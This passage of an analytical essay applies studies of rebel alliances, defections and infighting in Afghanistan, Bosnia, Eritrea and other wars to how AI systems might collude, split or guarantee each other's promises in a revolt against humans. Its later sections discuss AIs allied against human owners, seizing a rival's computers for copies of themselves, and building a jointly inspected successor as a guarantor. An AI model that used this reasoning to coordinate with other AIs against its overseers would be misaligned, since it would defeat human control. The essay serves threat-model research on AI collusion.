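Most of the party leaders agreed to share power, but fighting over Kabul began within days. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, a Pashtun party leader, rejected the agreement and shelled the city. He said he did so partly because Dostum's men were there. Abdul Ali Mazari, who led a Hazara party, fought against Hekmatyar and later alongside him. In January 1994, Dostum also joined Hekmatyar and attacked the commander he had helped to take Kabul.

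The Taliban, a mostly Pashtun religious movement with Pakistani support, appeared in the south later that year. In March 1995, while Massoud was attacking Mazari's forces, Mazari made a deal with the Taliban and let them take over some of his positions. They took him prisoner, and he died in their custody. In 1996 Hekmatyar became prime minister of the government he had been shelling, but the Taliban captured Kabul a few months later. Massoud, Dostum and Mazari's successor then formed an alliance in the north.

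According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, Abdul Malik, an Uzbek leader in the northern alliance, agreed in May 1997 to share power with the Taliban and let them into the city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later he realised that his group would have less power than he had hoped, so he joined two other ethnic groups and drove the Taliban out. But by the autumn of 1998 the Taliban controlled almost 90% of the country, and many of their fighters had once belonged to other sides.

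The mujahedin parties had fought the same enemy for more than a decade, but they fell out as soon as they had to divide control of the capital. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 had almost nothing to divide, so they never reached that stage.

### Winning as the weaker partner

Christia argues that armed groups want to be on the winning side but fear being the weaker partner in a winning alliance, because once the enemy is gone, nobody can make the stronger partner keep its promise to share power. This commitment problem divides allies as well as making rivals fight.

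Suppose a militia can join either of two sides. With its help, the stronger side would have an 80% chance of winning, and it promises the militia 30% of the power. The weaker side would have a 40% chance with the militia's help and would have to share power equally, because neither partner could dominate the other.

If the militia trusts both offers, it can expect 24% of the power from the stronger side and 20% from the weaker. But if it thinks the stronger side has only a 50% chance of keeping its promise, and will otherwise leave it with nothing, its expected share from that side falls to 12%. The militia should join the stronger side only if it is more than 83% sure that side will keep its promise. Otherwise, it does better by helping the weaker side, even though that may prolong the war.

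A group that reasons this way may leave its allies because they are doing too well. Christia therefore expects alliances to change most often when the groups are about equally strong, since a single battle can then make a partner too powerful. She expects fewer changes in a war against a strong government, as in Guatemala, than in a war where the government is weak, as in Lebanon.

Groups also split. When a group loses battles, some of its regions usually suffer more than others. Local commanders in those regions may then break away, join the enemy or overthrow their leader. A split changes the balance of power again, which gives other groups a reason to reconsider their alliances.

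Afghan leaders often said they were joining people like themselves. Christia thinks they usually chose an ally for its power and then looked for something the two groups had in common, such as religion or language, to justify the choice to their followers. Her main evidence is that alliances change repeatedly during a war, while ethnic and religious identities barely change.

This is a good argument against the idea that identity alone determines alliances, but identity could still limit which partners a group can choose. If a group's followers would accept only three of five possible partners, its leaders could change allies many times without choosing either of the other two.

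### How far identity limits the choice

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2* (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of Christia's book and her reply. One reviewer, Zachariah Mampilly, argued that she gives too little weight to ordinary fighters. In 2004 Karuna, the eastern commander of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, broke away and sided with the government. Many eastern Tamils stayed loyal to the Tigers, and others gave up fighting. In southern Sudan too, many fighters deserted commanders who had made deals with the government.

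Another reviewer, Paul Staniland, pointed out that some groups never allied, even when a leader who cared only about power might have changed sides. Massoud kept fighting the Taliban while others joined them or fled. In Yugoslavia during the Second World War, the Communists never sided with the fascist Ustashe. Christia replied that leaders can still manipulate their followers a great deal, and that losing some fighters doesn't refute her explanation of why leaders change sides. But a leader who expects to lose half his men by joining an enemy has a reason not to switch, so identity may influence even a leader who thinks only about power.

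The war in Bosnia is harder for Christia's theory to explain. Muslims and Croats began it as allies against the Serbs, who were the strongest side. In 1993 the two allies started fighting each other, although the Serbs had become even stronger. They made peace in 1994, which the third reviewer, Costantino Pischedda, attributes to American pressure. Christia answers that the balance of power within each region mattered more at that point than the national balance. That may be true, but she has no rule for when to look at regions instead of the country, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

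### Attacking other rebels first

The Afghan parties fought their biggest battles against each other after the government had fallen. Some other rebel groups fight each other while the government is still standing. Fjelde and Nilsson (2012), in *Rebels against Rebels*, studied 88 rebel groups in 37 conflicts between 1989 and 2007 that each involved at least two rebel groups. They found that 25 of the 88 fought another rebel group at some point, counting only fighting between two groups that killed at least 25 people in a year.

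The table shows the estimated risk that a group will fight other rebels in a given year, with and without each condition.

| Condition | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug crops grow in the war zone | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| The group has at most a third of all rebel troops | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| The state is weak | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| The group has at least two-thirds of all rebel troops | 0.5% | 1.9% |
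| The group controls territory | 0.6% | 1.4% |

These risks are for a group that is typical in every other respect. Many groups met several of the conditions at once, and across the study, groups fought other rebels in about 9% of the years. The estimates are also uncertain, so drug crops, for example, could add anywhere from 0.3 to 10.6 percentage points to the risk.

Fjelde and Nilsson think rebels fight each other over resources and influence in any later settlement. Drug crops and territory are worth taking from another group. Strong groups may want to remove small rivals before the government starts negotiating with them, and weak groups are easy targets. When the state is collapsing, each group's future depends more on the strength of the other rebels than on what the government will concede. But the data don't show which group attacked first or why.

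If the same holds for AIs, those allied against humans would have more reason to fight each other as humans grew weaker. The fighting might start too late to help humans.

Pischedda (2018), in *Wars within Wars*, used insurgencies in Ethiopia to explain when rebel groups attack each other. A group may attack when it can easily defeat a rival and become the dominant rebel force. It may also attack when it is quickly losing strength relative to the rival and prefers a desperate gamble to waiting. The danger is greatest between groups that recruit from the same people, since the winner can take over the loser's fighters and supporters.

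A powerful common enemy may not be enough to stop rebels from fighting each other. In his review of Christia's book, Pischedda listed several rebel groups that fought each other while the government was much stronger than any of them. In Algeria, the National Liberation Front destroyed its main rival between 1955 and 1957. By 1956 the Front had at most 20,000 regular fighters, while France had 400,000 troops in the country. The Tamil Tigers wiped out most other Tamil rebel groups in 1986, during their war with the Sri Lankan government. Christia replied that her theory is probabilistic, so such cases don't refute it.

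Fighting between rebels doesn't always save the government. Algeria won independence in 1962 under the rebel group that had destroyed its rival. Governments seem to gain more when a rebel faction joins them. Karuna's defection helped the Sri Lankan army defeat the Tigers in 2009, and local rebels in Iraq's Anbar province helped turn the war there against al-Qaeda when they left it to join American and Iraqi forces.

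An AI could gain even more than a rebel group from defeating a rival, because it can fill the rival's computers with copies of itself. Fighters taken over from a defeated rebel group may be disloyal to their new commander.

Having more rebel groups may also make fighting between them more likely, though the evidence is mixed. Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour (2012), in *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow*, studied movements for self-determination from 1960 to 2008. Movements with more factions had more fighting between them and more violence against the state. Fjelde and Nilsson found no significant effect of the number of groups, but they left out peaceful factions and included rebels who wanted to take over the whole country.

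Division can also make war with the government more likely to start. *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (Cunningham 2013) found that divided movements were much more likely to end up in a civil war. A government that makes a deal with one faction can't be sure what the others would accept or whether they will respect the deal. People negotiating with many AIs could have the same problem, because no single AI could promise that the rest would keep the peace.

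### Why some movements stay together

Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour (2012), in *A Plague of Initials*, argue that how divided a movement is depends on how many organisations it has, whether they share institutions that can hold them to common rules, and whether one is much stronger than the rest. They expect the most infighting where many organisations of similar strength share only weak institutions. They illustrate this with cases they already knew well, so the cases make the argument plausible but don't test it.

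Chechnya, which tried to break away from Russia, shows how institutions and a common enemy can each hold a movement together. In 1990 and 1991 the nationalist groups belonged to a joint congress and hardly fought one another. In 1993 their leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, dissolved the parliament when former allies challenged him, and clashes followed. Russia's invasion in December 1994 reunited them, but their unity depended mostly on the Russian threat. After the war ended in 1996, former commanders ran against each other for president, and the losers soon fought the winner's government.

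The Eritrean rebels fighting for independence from Ethiopia became much more united than the Afghan rebels. They were also badly divided in the 1970s, after a series of defections from the original rebel front. Two factions then merged to form the Eritrean People's Liberation Front (EPLF). By the early 1980s, the EPLF had driven the original front out of Eritrea and absorbed what was left of it. In May 1991 its army took the Eritrean capital, and its leaders formed a government without fighting each other for the city.

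Kabul fell less than a year later, but the result was very different. The Afghan parties had separate armies, and no joint body could punish a party that broke the agreement to share power. They also had separate suppliers, so a leader who quarrelled with the others could keep fighting. The EPLF had a single command, captured many of its weapons from the Ethiopian army, and raised money from Eritreans abroad through its own organisations. A commander who left would have had to find ammunition and pay elsewhere.

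The EPLF became united partly by destroying its rival, and its alliance with Ethiopian rebels did not last. Those rebels took power in Ethiopia in 1991, and in 1998 their government went to war with the one the EPLF had formed in Eritrea.

The Armenians of Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan, united with less bloodshed among themselves. As many as fifty paramilitary groups were active when their war began. In late 1992, a defence committee used the region's existing administration to merge the militias into one army, which worked closely with Armenia's. Azerbaijan's governments never managed to organise their own competing militias, and the Armenians were winning when a ceasefire took effect in 1994.

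Armenia's help made it easier to unite the militias, but outside support can also divide rebels. Bakke and colleagues note that a foreign state may prefer several weak clients to one strong movement that no longer needs it. In Fjelde and Nilsson's data, groups with support from a foreign government had almost four times the odds of fighting other rebels. Money alone doesn't create unity. Staniland points out that Pakistan backed Hekmatyar without success before it supported the Taliban, who stayed fairly united even after defeats.

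A threat to everyone's life can bring rivals together. Jewish political parties in occupied Poland formed separate resistance groups. By late 1942, most Polish Jews had been deported and the groups' members were certain that they would all be killed, so the groups combined into two main organisations, which fought together in the Warsaw Ghetto uprising of 1943. Repression seems to divide rebels more often than it unites them. *One for All*, a study of armed groups from 1946 to 2008, found that rebels were more likely to split after the state used massive violence against the civilians who supported them. Such violence weakens the ties between members and makes it harder for a group to coordinate.

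### Guarantees from outside

The political scientist Barbara Walter has argued that many civil wars continue because neither side can safely carry out a peace deal, even when both like its terms. Rebels usually have to hand over their weapons, and after that they can't punish the government for breaking its promises. They may therefore prefer to keep fighting unless an outside power is willing to protect whichever side disarms first.

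Rebels who disarm may also be in danger from other rebels. *Either with us or against us* (2026) reports that when a rebel group splits, former members who have given up their weapons can become targets of selective violence. Even a government that keeps its word might therefore be unable to protect them.

A guarantee from an outside power could also keep allies together. In the earlier example, the militia doubted that the stronger side would share power, so it helped the weaker one. If a guarantee raised the militia's confidence in the promise from 50% to 90%, it could expect 21.6% of the power from the stronger side, slightly more than the 20% it could get from the weaker. Neither Mazari nor Malik had such a guarantee when they made their deals with the Taliban.

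Outsiders might also split a rebel group by pressing it to negotiate, since some members will dislike any deal. Duursma and Fliervoet (2020) mention an earlier study of ethnic groups in which mediation was correlated with splits. The correlation disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors, so mediation itself may not have caused the splits.

AIs that wanted to overthrow humans would have trouble finding a guarantor, because a successful revolt would remove or disempower the courts and companies that enforce their ordinary deals. They would therefore need a replacement before they started, such as a successor AI that they built together and could each inspect. Otherwise, the weaker AIs would face the same choice Malik did, and they would be less able to reverse it two days later.

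### What carries over to AIs

The table applies six causes of division among rebels to AIs. Nobody has tested most of these judgements on AI systems. The last column also covers copies of one model that work for rival owners, as long as each is loyal to its owner.

| Cause of division | Copies of one model | Different models | AIs with rival owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local bases | Weak: copies have different tasks and data, but no home region | Partly: each may depend on its developer's computers | Yes: each depends on its owner's money and machines |
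| Rival leaders | Weak, unless each copy wants to lead | Yes, if their aims differ | Yes: an owner may forbid its AI to follow a rival's |
| Shifting strength | Weak: an update can improve every copy at once | Yes: a new release can overtake the others | Yes: an owner can also buy more computers |
| Distrust of promises | Only if copies want things for themselves | Yes, until they can check each other's aims | Yes, except for deals that a court will enforce |
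| Outside sponsors | Only if people favour some copies over others | Partly: developers can fund or retrain their own | Yes: the owner is the sponsor |
| Fear for one's life | Weak, if a surviving copy is an acceptable substitute | Yes, if the models want to keep running | Yes, if they want to keep running and the owner's defeat would end that |

Copies of one model have the fewest reasons to split, and AIs loyal to rival owners have the most. But similar groups can still fight each other. In Fjelde and Nilsson's study, groups that recruited along ethnic lines were more likely to fight other rebels, perhaps because they competed for the same supporters. Copies of one model can likewise compete for the same computer.

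Owners have more control over their AIs than most foreign sponsors have over rebels. Pakistan could stop sending weapons to an Afghan party, but it couldn't change what the party's leader wanted. A developer can retrain a model or shut it down. This should make alliances between rival companies' AIs harder to sustain, as long as the owners are paying attention and still control them.

The risk of losing followers also makes human leaders slower to change sides. Karuna lost many fighters when he did so. If an AI commanded a thousand obedient copies of itself, all of them might change sides with it at once. Alliances among such AIs could therefore shift more suddenly than those in Afghanistan, and an AI that knew this would have more reason to distrust its partners.

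Fear of death may matter less to AIs than to rebels. Joining the wrong alliance can get a militia's members killed, as happened to Mazari. An AI with a safe backup risks less by trusting a partner, if someone will run the backup again. Massive state violence also divides rebels by breaking the links between them. Shutting down servers or blocking messages could divide AIs in the same way, without threatening anything they value.

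### Revolts that are missing from the data

All these studies cover only groups that managed to fight. Fjelde and Nilsson include a rebel group only once its fighting with the government has killed 25 people in a year, and Christia includes a war only if it has killed 1,000. Both therefore leave out conspirators who never trusted each other enough to start a rebellion.

Suppose that 100 groups want to revolt, but distrust stops 80 of them before anyone hears about it. The other 20 each start a war, and in 10 of those wars the rebels later turn on each other. A researcher who studied only the wars would conclude that rebels split in half of all revolts, when distrust had stopped or divided 90 of the 100 groups.

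The data are also biased in the other direction, because both studies cover only wars with several parties and so leave out rebels who stayed in one organisation throughout. In 47 of Christia's 53 wars, at least one group split or fell to an internal takeover. Bakke and colleagues cite a study of all civil wars since 1989, which found splits in only about half. The two figures may rest on different definitions of a split, but the gap suggests that studying only wars with several parties makes rebels look more divided than they usually are.

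The revolts that never happened matter more for AIs, because there are no AI civil wars to study. A company that sees no sign of revolt can't tell whether its AIs are loyal or are disloyal but too distrustful of one another to act. A new way for AIs to make believable promises to each other poses little danger of revolt if they are loyal, but it could remove the distrust that may be all that holds them back.
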